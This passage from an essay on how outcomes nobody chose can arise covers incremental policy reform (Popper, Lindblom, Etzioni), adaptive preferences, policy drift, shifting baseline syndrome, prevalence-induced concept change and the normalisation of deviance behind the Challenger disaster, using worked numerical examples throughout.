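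Real Americans may resemble Zhang's residents in some respects. In a 1982 survey, 55.3 percent of black respondents said they would prefer a half-black, half-white neighbourhood. Yet in each of the eight metropolitan areas Zhang examined, at most 6 percent of black residents lived in one, according to the 1990 census. The gap could have other causes. Schelling left out organised exclusion and differences in income, and thought that both might deserve more concern than his own mechanism. Cerqueti, De Benedictis and Leone Sciabolazza (2021) also point out that segregation in American cities has weakened considerably since the 1970s, which the model doesn't explain. The model does show that the same separated city can be harmless or harmful, depending on what its residents want.

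### Compared with what, and according to whom?

An endorsement test should compare the outcome with a realistic alternative. Zhang's residents would prefer a mixed city to a segregated one, but can have one only if something prevents or discourages swaps that two people want to make. So we should ask them whether they would accept limits on moving, or pay for incentives to stay, in exchange for mixed neighbourhoods. Some might refuse. Restrictions may not be the only option, since *Cities at Play* (2026) proved for a generalised version of Schelling's model that either welfare is already comparable to the best possible or targeted investment in neighbourhoods pays off.

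The answer also depends on who is asked. The first man to follow Ferguson's leader presumably did so willingly, but his descendants had no say in their subordination. A survey taken after a change can also mislead, because the people who disliked the change most may have left. If some residents of Ithaca moved away because they couldn't manage without a train, a survey of the city ten years later would miss them and make the closure look more popular than it was.

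The people who answer should know the whole result and what they would give up for it, since they have already shown that they accept each step. But a description can't tell them everything about a life they haven't tried. They may reject it because it is unfamiliar, or accept it because they can't imagine what they will miss. They would know more if they were asked afterwards, but that raises a different problem.

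### Approval after the fact

A change can alter the people who judge it, so that they now approve of something they would have rejected beforehand. The Norwegian philosopher Jon Elster discussed such cases in his chapter of Sen and Williams's *Utilitarianism and beyond* (1982). He calls a preference adaptive if people have unconsciously adjusted what they want to what they can get. His example is the fox in the fable, who can't reach the grapes and decides they are sour.

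Suppose a farm labourer doesn't want to live in the city, moves there anyway and comes to prefer it. If he has learned what city life is like, his later judgement is better informed and should count for more. If he has merely got used to it, he would come to prefer the farm again after some time back there. Elster treats such a reversal as the practical sign of adaptation, though he admits that it isn't perfect. A preference can be permanent without coming from knowledge, as an addict's craving may be.

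Elster's hardest case is based on the Industrial Revolution. He supposes that people were content before it and would have voted against it. Afterwards they would vote to keep it, even though their wants have grown faster than their incomes and they are less satisfied than before. Adding up satisfaction supports the earlier vote, but Elster thinks this is the wrong answer. The people had been content partly because they couldn't imagine anything better, and he thinks a gain in autonomy can be worth some frustration.

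This is a convincing objection to using contentment as the only measure, but it depends on being able to recognise an autonomous want, and Elster admits he has no definition of one. As a partial substitute, he points out that if someone wants a thing and knows he is free to refuse it, a lack of alternatives can't be the reason he wants it.

Approval of each step is much weaker evidence than approval of the whole. Elster borrows an example from the economist Carl Christian von Weizsäcker, in which a man always craves whatever he has less of. In whole numbers, it works like this:

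| | Loaves | Cheeses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Start | 4 | 12 |
| After swap 1 | 6 | 4 |
| After swap 2 | 2 | 6 |
| After swap 3 | 3 | 2 |

The man is pleased with every swap, because each one gives him more of what he was short of. But after three swaps he has fewer loaves and fewer cheeses than he started with. He is worse off by both his earlier and his later tastes, so nobody has to decide which should count. Von Weizsäcker is more optimistic about people who grow attached to what they have. In *Democracy, the Market, and Human Behaviour*, he argues that welfare economics can be extended to cover them.

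Neither the earlier nor the later judgement should automatically take priority. If we always favoured the earlier one, people could never endorse anything they had to experience before they could appreciate it. Always favouring the later one would justify anything people can get used to. The later judgement deserves more weight when people know both ways of life and could still go back, but don't want to.

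### When there is no way back

Being able to go back is also valuable because it lets people correct a mistake. Suppose a change has a 60 percent chance of being worth $10 to each person and a 40 percent chance of costing each person $10, and the only way to find out which is to try it. If the change is permanent, its expected value is $2 per person. If people can undo it immediately and at no cost, they will keep it only if it turns out well, so its expected value is $6 per person. The change is worth making either way, but permanence lowers its expected value by $4 per person. Economists call this difference quasi-option value. Unlike the option demand at Ithaca, it depends on what people expect to learn.

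The loss of reversibility is therefore a separate reason to object to a change, even one that people approve of today, because they may later find they were mistaken and be unable to undo it. But the $4 disappears if people are certain from the start that the change is good, and keeping an old option available costs money, as the Ithaca trains did. Sometimes people also want a change to be hard to reverse. Elster mentions couples who marry partly to stop themselves from leaving each other on a whim, and few people would want the abolition of slavery to be easy to reverse.

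A group may be unable to go back even though each of its members is free to move. Schelling noted that when a city is completely segregated and nobody will accept being in a very small minority, "somebody has to move first and nobody will". Similarly, Zhang's residents would all like a mixed neighbourhood, but the first person to move would be the only member of his group there. Elster's sign of a free preference is therefore less useful for shared outcomes. The residents' freedom to move doesn't show that they approve of the city they have made.

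### A criterion for harmful drift

An outcome nobody chose is harmful if the people who live with it would switch to a realistic alternative, knowing what they had before and what they would have to give up to switch. If their tastes have changed along the way, the judgment of people who have lived under both arrangements and could still choose either should count most. Losing the ability to go back is a harm in itself if nobody decided to give it up, although the benefits of the change may outweigh that harm.

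Whoever applies the criterion has to choose an alternative for comparison, and almost any outcome looks bad next to an imaginary one with no drawbacks. When people disagree, the criterion doesn't specify whether to count votes or pledges. It also lets critics dismiss approval they dislike by saying that people have merely adapted. Critics should have to support that claim, for example by showing that people never had a real chance to refuse the change or that their preferences reverse when they return to the earlier situation.

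Its most serious weakness is that the best witnesses, people who have known both arrangements, become fewer every year. The slower the drift, the fewer are left by the time anyone thinks to ask them. In Ithaca, for example, nobody under 65 was alive when the last passenger train left.

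## Is stepwise reform especially prone to unwanted results?

Stepwise reform and large plans can both lead to outcomes that a country's people would have rejected, and nobody has a reliable count of which does so more often. The case against small steps is strongest when they cause a harm that no organised group or agency has a reason to complain about.

### Repairs instead of blueprints

Karl Popper (1902–1994) wrote his defence of gradual reform during the Second World War. The rise of fascism, including in his native Austria, prompted him to begin it, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*. In *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945), he rejected "utopian" engineering, which rebuilds a whole society from a blueprint, and recommended "piecemeal social engineering". A piecemeal engineer looks for the worst evils people suffer now, such as unemployment or untreated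 illness, and fights them one at a time. Popper thought that people who would never agree on an ideal society could often agree to end a particular misery. He expected a failed reform of one institution, such as health insurance, to do limited damage and be fairly easy to correct. In *The Poverty of Historicism*, he added that reformers should avoid changes too large for them to tell which cause produced which effect.

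Charles Lindblom (1917–2018) reached a similar position by asking how officials actually make decisions. His article "The Science of 'Muddling Through'" (1959) describes an official who considers only a few options, all close to existing policy, and knowingly ignores some of their important consequences. Options that resemble past policies are easier to predict and more likely to pass. The official can ignore a consequence if some other agency or interest group cares about it and will object. Lindblom called this mutual adjustment. In a passage that a marketing blog reprinted as *Relevance as Well as Realism* (2012), he gives the example of income distribution. No part of the American government had an overall policy on it, but farm groups, labour unions, tax authorities and school boards together produced one.

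### The charge

The case against governing in this way has four premises:

1. Reforms answer visible harms.
2. Reformers judge each reform against the present.
3. Each reform changes the present.
4. Nobody is responsible for the sum.

The conclusion is that the sum can go where nobody would have agreed to go.

This argument is incomplete. If everyone gains from every step, counting all its effects, and nobody's tastes change, then everyone must prefer the end to the beginning, even if each step is judged against a new status quo. For the result to be unwanted, one of these conditions must fail. In the committee that voted its way from x to y, a different member lost each time. Stepwise reform is most likely to go wrong because a step has an effect that nobody counted.

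Suppose a city adds safety checks to its building approval process one at a time. Each check prevents $10 million of damage a year but slows every check already in place, and each delay costs $3 million a year. The first check therefore gains the city $10 million a year, the second $7 million, the third $4 million and the fourth $1 million, but the fifth loses $2 million. If the council sees only the damage prevented, all the checks look equally good. After eight checks, the city is $4 million a year worse off than with none, and $26 million a year worse off than if it had stopped at four.

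Stepwise reform does largely respond to visible harms, as Popper and Lindblom both recommended. *Policy Adoption*, a textbook chapter on how governments decide, describes small-step decisions as "essentially remedial". But legislators do sometimes act on forecasts. In 1983 the US Congress raised the age for a full state pension from 65 to 67, starting with people who would turn 62 in 2000 and finishing with those who would turn 62 in 2022. Even then, Congress acted only because the pension fund was about to run short.

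Reformers usually compare a proposal with the present, but they can make other comparisons too. The council could compare its eight checks with four, or with none, provided somebody remembers or recorded what approval was like before the first check. Popper asked reformers to compare their results with what they had expected, which would have exposed the delays.

Each reform changes the present, but this is harmless if people can undo the change. In 1988 Congress extended Medicare, the health insurance programme for older Americans, to cover catastrophic illness, and charged the better-off among them an extra tax to pay for it. They protested, and Congress repealed most of the law in 1989. Reforms usually get harder to reverse with time, though, as firms invest and agencies hire staff on the assumption that a rule will last.

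Lindblom himself supplied evidence that nobody is responsible for the combined result of separate decisions. In *Decision-Making in Taxation and Expenditures* (1961), he pointed out that Congress passed a series of separate spending bills and never enacted the budget as a whole, so it often ran a deficit without having decided to. He wrote that major policies could be "simply upon us without deliberate and explicit choice".

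He denied that a comprehensive review would help, because the budget document ran to 2,000 pages and no committee could make the thousands of comparisons a real overview would require. Congress tried something similar in 1974, when it created budget committees and a Congressional Budget Office to track the total. The federal government has run a deficit in all but four years since then. Recessions, wars and tax cuts explain much of that, so the deficits don't prove that the overview was useless, but making somebody responsible for a total evidently doesn't guarantee control of it.

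### Too timid or too aimless?

The Israeli political scientist Yehezkel Dror asked in the title of a 1964 article whether muddling through was science or inertia. He argued that Lindblom's method suits only a society where present policies are broadly satisfactory and neither the problems nor the means of dealing with them change much. Otherwise, officials make small adjustments to a policy that was wrong to begin with. A health ministry can't meet a new epidemic by raising last year's budget by 3 percent. Dror also feared that officials would use Lindblom's article as an excuse to avoid anything new.

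The sociologist Amitai Etzioni made a different complaint in his article "Mixed-Scanning" (1967), that small steps might go round in circles, or scatter in many directions and lead nowhere. The economist Kenneth Boulding had joked in a 1964 review that we stagger through history like a drunk, putting "one disjointed incremental foot after another".

Boulding's joke about the drunk is a weaker objection to stepwise reform than it sounds. A drunk who takes 100 one-yard steps, each in a random direction, typically ends up about ten yards from where he started. He would end up 100 yards away only if he took every step in the same direction. Aimless reform likewise wastes effort but seldom moves policy far, because changes add up to a large drift only under steady pressure in one direction.

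Etzioni argued that one source of such pressure is bargaining, which favours powerful, organised interests and neglects people who are poor or unorganised. If the same groups win a little every year, their gains add up. He also pointed out that Lindblom's theory doesn't cover the few fundamental decisions, such as going to war, that set the context for many small ones. At the start of the Korean War, for instance, the United States roughly doubled the share of national output it spent on defence.

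Etzioni's alternative, mixed scanning, combines a rough view of everything with a close view of a few places. He explained it with weather satellites. Photographing the whole sky in detail would produce more data than anyone could use, while watching only the places where storms had formed before would miss a storm anywhere else. He proposed two cameras, one covering the whole sky roughly and the other examining whatever looked suspicious in the first camera's pictures. As examples from American government, *Policy Adoption* mentions five- or ten-year budget projections and the president's Council of Economic Advisers, which watches the whole economy as well as particular trouble spots.

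This advice is sensible, but it suits sudden events better than slow change. Etzioni conceded that two cameras could miss trouble that only a detailed picture would show. A change of 1 percent a year is not noticeable in any single wide picture, and observers will find it only by comparing this year's picture with one from twenty years ago. Fundamental decisions also tend to follow an event that forces them, such as an invasion, and slow change may never produce such an event.

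In "Thinking Big, Thinking Small, and Not Thinking at All" (1979), Robert Goodin and Ilmar Waldner attacked the claim that reformers learn what works by taking small steps. They argued that people learn little from a trial if they have no theory of how its effects arise. Suppose a lake can absorb 100 tonnes of fertiliser a year before its fish die, and a county starts at zero and permits ten tonnes more each year. Inspectors find healthy fish for ten years and dead fish in the eleventh. If the fish die only after a five-year delay, the county will have raised the permitted amount by another 50 tonnes a year before anyone sees the damage. The inspectors need some idea of the lake's limit and the delay, and they can't learn either from ten years of healthy fish.

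This objection is the most serious because it applies even to honest officials who want to learn. In *Explaining the Variable Utility of Disjointed Incrementalism*, Lustick (1980) argued that the logic of muddling through itself implies four conditions that make it less useful. He used these conditions to explain why some organisations with complex tasks had become centralised and planned.

### The defence

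Lindblom's main reply to the charge is that almost every neglected value has a watchdog, a group or agency that protects it. A watchdog can repair damage that others have done, or anticipate and prevent it. Both are easier when policy changes in small steps, because other people's moves are predictable and each does limited damage. In the city with the building checks, a builders' association would probably notice the delays by the third or fourth check and tell the council.

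He argued that many groups, each defending a partial view, often take account of more of what a society values than one group trying to consider everything. He didn't claim that this always works. One agency may destroy something before another can act to protect it, and some watchdogs are weak.

Lindblom responded to the complaint about timidity in "Still Muddling, Not Yet Through" (1979), arguing that a quick series of small changes can transform a society sooner than a rare large one. He blamed the slowness of American policy on the number of people who could veto a change. Social Science Works' *Charles Lindblom on the Market, Elites, Inequality and our Inability to Think* likewise argues that Dror and Etzioni confuse small steps with conservatism, since the size of a step does not determine its direction or how soon the next one follows.

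Social Security, the American state pension, is a good example of stepwise reform. The 1935 law covered retired workers in commerce and industry, roughly half the workforce. Congress added widows and children in 1939, disabled workers in 1956 and automatic increases for inflation in 1972. The psychologist Karl Weick argued in *Small Wins* (1984) that modest successes can build on each other, because a series of concrete, completed results attracts allies and deters opponents.

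That answers Dror, but it makes the original charge more worrying. If small steps can add up to a large change, that change may be one people don't want. And if early wins deter opponents, the people who might have stopped a later step may already have given up.

The best argument from defenders of stepwise reform is that comprehensive plans have unintended results too, often on a larger scale. In 1958 the Chinese government began the Great Leap Forward, a plan to transform farming and industry within a few years. Local officials who feared punishment reported harvests far larger than the real ones. The state took grain based on those reports, and tens of millions of people starved. Having someone responsible for the overall result did not prevent the famine. Popper had predicted this kind of failure in general terms. He argued that people who carry out a grand plan must suppress many complaints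 to keep it going, and so they stop hearing about its mistakes.

A dictatorship's worst disaster doesn't fairly represent all large reforms, since democratic governments also make big changes at once, and some of those changes succeed. But the four premises show only that small steps can end badly. To show that small steps are especially likely to end badly, these critics would have had to compare them with plans made by similar governments for similar problems, and none did.

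### When is there no watchdog?

Suppose a rule costs each of 10 million people $2 a year and brings each of five companies $3 million. The public loses $20 million and the companies gain $15 million, so the rule does more harm than good. Each company can afford lawyers to defend its $3 million, but nobody will write a letter over $2. A hundred such rules would cost each person $200 a year, which is enough to make people angry, but each rule accounts for only $2 of that.

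People also can't organise against a harm if they don't know about it or are not yet born. Sometimes watchdogs exist but focus on other institutions. Seifter (2018) found that American state agencies often lack the scrutiny that federal agencies receive. They are generally less transparent, fewer watchdog groups follow them, and the newspapers that used to cover them are shrinking. Lindblom's argument may therefore hold for federal agencies but fail for state ones, even under the same constitution and with the same kind of small steps.

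By 1979 Lindblom had become more pessimistic. He still thought mutual adjustment worked on ordinary questions, but doubted that it worked on what he called the grand issues, such as the distribution of wealth and the power of corporations. He thought wealth and business influence had shaped opinion on those issues so thoroughly that few groups challenged the existing arrangement. His example from 1959 now looks awkward, because American incomes have become considerably more unequal since about 1980, although economists disagree about how much of the increase remains after taxes and benefits. Many groups defended their own members' incomes over those years, but few were responsible for the overall distribution.

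### Two good reforms that each do harm

Even a reformer who counts every effect can make people worse off by fixing one thing at a time. In 1956 the economists Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster published their general theory of the second best, which explains why. An economy works as well as possible only if it meets a set of conditions, for example that prices everywhere equal the full cost of production. If it cannot meet one of them, meeting the others is no longer generally the best policy, so removing one distortion can do harm.

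A hypothetical town has a single cement company. A tonne of cement costs $20 to make and does $30 of damage to the neighbours through dust, so its full cost is $50. At $100 a tonne nobody buys any, and each $1 cut in the price raises sales by 1,000 tonnes a year. The company makes the most profit by charging $60 and selling 40,000 tonnes. The ideal output is 50,000 tonnes, because the last tonne is then worth $50 to its buyer, which equals its full cost. The company's high price, set for its own profit, happens to keep the dust near the ideal level.

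The town can break up the monopoly, charge producers $30 a tonne for the dust, or do both. The table gives the yearly net benefit, which is the cement's value to its buyers minus the cost of making it and the damage from the dust.

| | No charge for dust | $30 charge for dust |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Monopoly | $1,200,000 | $937,500 |
| Competition | $800,000 | $1,250,000 |

Competition alone cuts the price to $20 and doubles sales to 80,000 tonnes, but the extra dust does more harm than the cheaper cement does good. The charge alone raises the monopolist's price from $60 to $75 and cuts sales to 25,000 tonnes, which is too few. Each reform addresses a real harm but makes the town worse off by itself, while the two together leave it better off than before.

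The theory doesn't imply that single reforms usually backfire. If the dust did only $5 of damage per tonne, breaking up the monopoly would raise the net benefit from $2.2 million to $2.8 million, even without a charge on the dust. To tell whether a reform will help, reformers need to know how the two problems interact, and an agency that deals only with monopolies may have nobody who measures dust.

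The same table illustrates a local peak, a position that is better than everything one step away but not the best available. A careful town would try competition, see the loss and go back, then do the same with the charge, and so stay at $1,200,000. A careless town that ignored the loss from competition might later add the charge because of complaints about dust, and so reach $1,250,000. Trial and error protects a town from harmful changes, but it can also keep the town from making two changes that help only when combined.

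Computer scientists know the problem well from programs that look for the best solution by making small changes and keeping the improvements. They deal with it by restarting the search from several places, or by letting the program accept a few changes that make the solution worse. In *Incrementalism*, Bendor (2015) found that Lindblom's strategy as a whole had almost disappeared from discussion, but that its parts, including local search, were thriving in fields such as computer science. Researchers in these fields often combine those parts with optimisation methods from the comprehensive approach that Lindblom criticised.

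A government can't easily try several starting points for a country, but it can make a large change all at once. Until 1967 Swedes drove on the left while all their land neighbours drove on the right. No driver could begin the change alone, and switching one type of vehicle at a time would have caused many fatal crashes. Sweden moved all its traffic to the right in the early hours of 3 September 1967. In a 1955 referendum, 83 percent of voters had rejected the change, so a large step doesn't guarantee that people have endorsed the result either.

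### When the rule stays the same

A policy can also go wrong when nobody changes it, because its results may change even if the rule stays the same. *Lindblom's lament*, an article on Lindblom's legacy, points out that he spent very little time on the possibility of doing nothing.

The political scientist Jacob Hacker made policy drift an important part of the study of welfare states. Drift is a change in what a rule achieves because circumstances change while the rule stays the same. In "Privatizing Risk without Privatizing the Welfare State" (2004), he argued that American social programmes had mostly survived attempts to cut them, but protected people against a shrinking share of the risks they faced because the programmes hadn't kept up with changes in jobs and families. Drift suits opponents of a programme who lack the votes to repeal it, since they need only block attempts to update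 it.

The American federal minimum wage rose to $7.25 an hour in July 2009 and was still $7.25 at the start of 2026. Consumer prices had risen by about 50 percent, so the wage bought only what $4.83 would have bought in 2009. The loss averaged about 2.5 percent a year, or about 18 cents an hour in the first year. Thirty states and the District of Columbia set higher minimums, so the drift mattered most to workers in the other twenty states.

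The Senate contributed to this outcome in 2021, when it voted 58 to 42 against adding a $15 minimum to a relief bill. But the senators who opposed that increase were not choosing a minimum of $4.83. To apply an endorsement test, suppose Congress had been asked in 2009 to cut the minimum wage by a third over the next sixteen and a half years. A majority would probably have refused, although some economists and employers would have welcomed the cut because they think a high minimum reduces employment.

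Small, regular steps would have prevented this drift. Many states now raise their minimum wages each year in line with prices. In 1981 Congress passed a similar rule for income tax, adjusting the brackets for prices every year from 1985. Before then, inflation pushed Americans into higher brackets even when their pay bought no more than before, so the government collected more without anyone voting for a tax rise.

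## Why do people and organisations miss slow change?

People usually judge the present against what they remember, and they remember recent years best. Organisations often judge a risk by what happened the last time they took it. In both cases, each comparison can show almost no change even as things change a great deal over decades. The story usually used to illustrate this, of a frog that sits in slowly heated water until it boils, is a legend. When the German physiologist Friedrich Goltz tried it in 1869, only frogs whose brains he had removed stayed in the water.

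### Starting from what you find

In a one-page article in 1995, the fisheries biologist Daniel Pauly argued that each generation of fisheries scientists treats the fish stocks at the start of its own career as normal. Stocks shrink during that career, and the next generation takes the smaller stocks as its starting point. Pauly called this shifting baseline syndrome. Suppose a stock falls by 2 percent a year and a career lasts 30 years. Each generation sees a loss of about 45 percent, but over three successive careers the stock falls by 84 percent, and the last generation of scientists never saw the original stock.

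Pauly thought scientists should take old anecdotes more seriously. One of his examples came from a colleague's grandfather, who fished for mackerel between Denmark and Sweden in the 1920s and was annoyed by the bluefin tuna that kept getting tangled in his nets.

The Ecologist's *Public unable to accurately gauge environmental degradation, say scientists* describes a later test in the Yorkshire village of Cherry Burton. Researchers asked 50 villagers which birds were most common there in 2006 and which had been most common 20 years earlier. Young and old were equally accurate about 2006, but only older residents could correctly name the birds that had been most common 20 years before.

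The pattern is common beyond that one small village. Soga and Gaston (2024), in *Global synthesis indicates widespread occurrence of shifting baseline syndrome*, reviewed 73 studies that compared older and younger people, mostly fishers and farmers. In 55 of the 64 measures with a clear direction, older people had the higher baseline, meaning that they reported more decline or remembered a healthier environment. The review counted only the direction of each result, not its size, and found no study that had followed the same people over time.

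Older people would report more change even if everybody's memory were perfect, because they have lived through more of it. They may also remember the past as richer than it was. To separate these possibilities, researchers need measurements to compare with people's answers. Gao, zu Ermgassen and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing environmental misperceptions for nature recovery*, had such measurements for a new district of Harbin in China, where the river held 79 fish species in the 1970s, 34 in 2000 and 64 in 2020. Most of the 1,018 people they surveyed were right about how green space, water quality and fish had changed.

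Age made no significant difference to how much these people knew, but the length of their experience did. Other things being equal, someone who first knew the area ten years later gave about 16 percent fewer correct answers. Respondents also tended to say that things had improved. Things had improved since the recent arrivals came, but people who were there before 2009 should have remembered a decline before the improvement. So people can judge a large local change fairly well, though some of the correct answers may have come from optimism.

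### How long does strange weather stay strange?

Baselines can also shift within a few years, much faster than one generation replaces another. Moore, Obradovich and colleagues (2019), in *Rapidly declining remarkability of temperature anomalies may obscure public perception*, counted how often Americans mentioned the weather in 2.18 billion Twitter posts from 2014 to 2016. For each county and week, they compared the temperature with the local average for the same week in 1981–1990. They then checked whether people commented less on unusual temperatures after their county had had several years of them.

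Unusual cold in cold weeks and unusual heat in hot, humid weeks prompted people to post more about the weather, but this effect had disappeared after about five years of the same anomaly. The pattern is consistent with people judging what is normal by the weather from two to eight years earlier, with years two to four counting most.

People might have stopped commenting because the weather no longer bothered them. To check, the researchers used software to score the mood of posts that didn't mention the weather. Extreme temperatures made those posts gloomier, even after five to ten years of exposure.

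When people's baseline for what is normal follows a few years behind a steady trend, the gap between the two stays small. If a town warms by 0.04°C a year and its residents compare each year with the weather five years earlier, they see a difference of 0.2°C, and they still see 0.2°C a century later, when the town is 4°C warmer. Ordinary year-to-year variation easily hides a gap that small. Moore and colleagues applied their estimated baseline to simulations of this century with very high emissions, and on average 26 percent of years were still cooler than people would expect.

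The study covers average temperatures, and people may keep noticing storms, floods and fires for longer. People who post less about the heat do not necessarily doubt that the climate is changing.

### Turning a trend into events

If people overlook a trend because no single year stands out, showing them something that either happens or doesn't may help. Liu, Snell and colleagues (2025) tested this with graphs in *Binary climate data visuals amplify perceived impact of climate change*. In their main experiment, some people saw the average winter temperatures of a fictional town, while others saw whether its lake had frozen each winter. The researchers generated the two sets of data so that the trend was equally strong in both.

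Across experiments with 799 people, those who saw the freezing record thought climate change had affected a fictional town more than those who saw the temperature record did. The effect size was d = 0.40 (95 percent confidence interval 0.26 to 0.54), where d is the difference between the two groups' average ratings divided by the typical spread of individual ratings. At that size, a random person from the freezing group gives a higher rating than a random person from the temperature group about 61 percent of the time. According to SciComm Bites' *Graphs that make the frog jump*, the average rating was 7.5 out of 10 in the freezing group and 6.6 in the temperature group.

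In a follow-up, 73 percent of those who saw freezing records thought they saw a point where the pattern changed, compared with 56 percent of those who saw temperatures. *Informing the Boiling Frog*, the researchers' own account, calls this sudden shift an "illusion" because the underlying change was gradual. The graph that best alerts people to the trend therefore gives some of them a wrong idea of its shape. The researchers accept that emotion may also have contributed, since the town had a tradition of skating on the lake and the freezing record showed the loss of something people enjoyed. The experiments measured what people thought of the change, not whether they would act on it.

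### When the standard moves instead

People can also make the opposite mistake and see change in something that has stayed the same. In *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018) showed 21 Harvard students 1,000 dots, one at a time, and asked whether each was blue. At first, half the dots came from the blue half of a range from purple to blue. For some students, that share then fell in stages to 6 percent, and they began to call dots blue that they had earlier called not blue.

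People still widened their idea of blue when researchers warned them that blue dots would become rarer, or told them to be consistent and offered $10 to the five who managed it best. The same thing happened when 48 students judged whether faces were threatening, and when 84 students decided which research proposals were too unethical to allow. When the researchers made blue dots more common in an experiment with 22 students, the students rejected dots that they had earlier accepted as blue.

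Suppose an inspector grades complaints from 1 to 10 and reports those graded 7 or higher as serious. In her first year she receives ten complaints at each grade, so she reports 40 serious cases. Some years later, the number at each of the top four grades has halved, but she has started to treat grades 5 and 6 as serious too, so she reports 40 again. She would also have reported 40 if the number at each of those top four grades had doubled instead and she had come to count only grades 9 and 10.

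People who rely on their impressions can overlook a harm that is spreading or keep finding one that is disappearing. Anyone who warns about drift should worry about the second mistake, because they may be seeing more cases only because they have become stricter about what counts.

The effect depends on whether people are told if their judgements are right. In *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions* (Lyu, Levari and colleagues, 2021), people judged the colour of dots with and without feedback after each answer, based on a fixed line in the middle of the colour range. Without feedback, they widened the category of blue as blue dots became rarer, as before, but with feedback they became more reluctant to call a dot blue. In the pilot experiment, the widening had an effect size of 0.6 and the narrowing one of 1.2. Feedback based on a fixed standard therefore stopped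 the category from widening, but people overcorrected, much as people searching simulated airport baggage miss more weapons when weapons are rare.

The effect also doesn't appear in every kind of judgement. Albrecht and Spektor, in *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change*, cite research that found it in judgements of women's body size but not men's. A session with coloured dots lasts about an hour, so the experiments can't show how far a standard moves over a career.

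### How NASA came to accept damaged seals

Engineers can miss slow change despite written standards and formal reviews, as happened with the space shuttle's two booster rockets. Each booster came in segments, and a pair of rubber O-rings sealed each joint against hot gas. NASA and Morton Thiokol, which built the boosters, expected no hot gas to reach the rings, so any damage meant that a joint was not working as designed. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan traced how NASA and Thiokol responded when they kept finding damage.

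1. In November 1981, after the second shuttle flight, engineers found that gas had eaten 0.053 inches into one ring. They blamed flaws in the putty that shielded it, and the flights went on.
2. In early 1984 the damage returned. Tests had shown that a ring could lose 0.095 inches and still hold at about three times the normal pressure, so NASA accepted some erosion as a risk with a known margin.
3. In January 1985, after the coldest launch so far, engineers found soot between the two rings of a joint. Gas had got past the first ring. They expected the second ring to hold if this happened again, and they thought such cold weather unlikely to return soon.
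4. In April 1985 a first ring failed to seal and gas ate into the second. NASA formally barred further launches until someone had dealt with the problem, then waived the bar for each flight that followed.
5. On 27 January 1986, with a freezing night forecast, Thiokol's engineers advised against launching if the joints were colder than 53°F (12°C). NASA managers challenged the evidence, partly because gas had also leaked past a ring at 75°F. Thiokol's managers withdrew the advice. *Challenger* broke up 73 seconds after launch the next morning, killing all seven people on board.

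Vaughan called this process the normalisation of deviance. A group finds a departure from what it expected, reviews the evidence by the proper procedure and decides that the departure is acceptable. That decision then becomes the standard for judging the next departure. In her account, the managers followed the rules and did not knowingly risk lives. At each review, they compared the latest damage with damage they had already accepted.

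Each safe return also seemed to confirm the last decision, but it was weak evidence. If each flight had a 1 in 35 chance of losing the shuttle, there would still be an even chance of 24 safe flights in a row, the number the programme completed before *Challenger* was lost.

### Pushed towards an edge nobody can see

The Danish engineer Jens Rasmussen proposed a general model of such drift in "Risk management in a dynamic society" (1997). He pictured people working within a space bounded by bankruptcy, unbearable workload and accidents. Managers cut costs to avoid bankruptcy, and workers find easier ways to do things to avoid exhaustion. Both pressures tend to move practice towards the accident boundary. People feel the cost and the effort every day, but they have no signal of how close they are to an accident.

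Even a weak push can produce a large change over time. Suppose the drunk in Boulding's joke walks along a line and, on average, takes 55 of every 100 one-yard steps towards a cliff and 45 away from it. After 100 steps, the push has moved him an average of ten yards towards the cliff. Chance alone could have moved him that far, so an observer could easily miss the push. After 10,000 steps, the push has moved him an average of 1,000 yards, while chance typically accounts for only about 100.

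Safety checks can make the limit of safe operation even harder to see. Suppose a crew makes two dangerous errors a year, and two independent checks each catch 90 percent of them. An accident then happens about once in 50 years. If the crew drops one check to save time, the rate rises to once in five years, but the crew still has a slightly better than even chance of going three years without an accident. It may then reasonably conclude that the check was a waste of time. Pilots who rely on automation can lose manual skill in the same way, without having a bad flight that would alert them to the loss.

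One of Rasmussen's examples was the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise*, which left the Belgian port of Zeebrugge in March 1987 with its bow doors open and capsized, killing 193 people. The crewman who should have closed the doors was asleep, and the captain had no indicator on the bridge to show whether they were shut. The crew was under pressure to leave promptly. The bow was low in the water because the ship had taken on ballast so that the port's ramp could reach its upper car deck. Different people had made these arrangements for their own reasons, and none of them could see how much the others had reduced the safety margin.

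Rasmussen doubted that campaigns urging people to be careful would have much lasting effect, because the pressures of cost and workload are constant. He recommended making the edge of safe practice visible and teaching people to recognise and cope with it. His model explains why practice might drift in one direction, but it doesn't predict how fast or where the edge is.

### Is this only obvious afterwards?

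Investigators of a disaster know the outcome, which makes the path to it look clearer than it was. In 1975 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave people an account of an obscure nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. Those who had read how it ended rated that ending as more likely than other readers did, even when he asked them to answer as if they didn't know. To avoid this problem, Vaughan worked from documents written at the time. She criticised earlier accounts for treating the O-ring warnings as clear when they had been weak and mixed with good news.

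A second problem, which her care over the documents doesn't solve, is that researchers tend to choose cases that ended badly. Suppose 1,000 chemical plants all tolerate some departures from their own rules, and ten of them explode. Investigators will find tolerated departures at all ten and may blame them for the explosions, although the other 990 plants had them too. Accounts of drift rarely include organisations that drifted without harm, or those that noticed and corrected themselves.

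NASA sometimes acted on warning signs. In 1983, after the lining of a booster's nozzle nearly burned through during a flight, it took the next shuttle off the launch pad and replaced a suspect nozzle. That decision is much less famous than the O-ring decisions because no accident followed it.

The loss of the shuttle *Columbia* in 2003 suggests that *Challenger* was not an isolated case. NASA had come to treat strikes by insulating foam as a maintenance problem, until one piece made a hole in a wing. The accident board found that foam had come loose on more than 80 percent of the flights for which it had pictures, and it compared the foam to the O-rings. But investigators examined this case, too, because it had ended in disaster. Vaughan and Rasmussen give a believable account of how drift can cause accidents, but they don't show how often it does. Like the critics of stepwise reform, writers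 on drift need a comparison group. Someone would have to record tolerated departures from standards at many organisations before any accident, then follow all the organisations, including those where nothing went wrong.

### What makes slow change visible

People notice slow change more reliably when they compare the present with a fixed point. The warming town always looked 0.2°C too warm by the five-year standard, but it was eventually 4°C warmer than in its first year. But the result depends on the year chosen. Harbin's river has nearly twice as many species of fish as in 2000, but about a fifth fewer than in the 1970s. Someone who wants to show progress or decline can pick the year to match, so it is best to choose the reference point before knowing the result and to publish the whole series.

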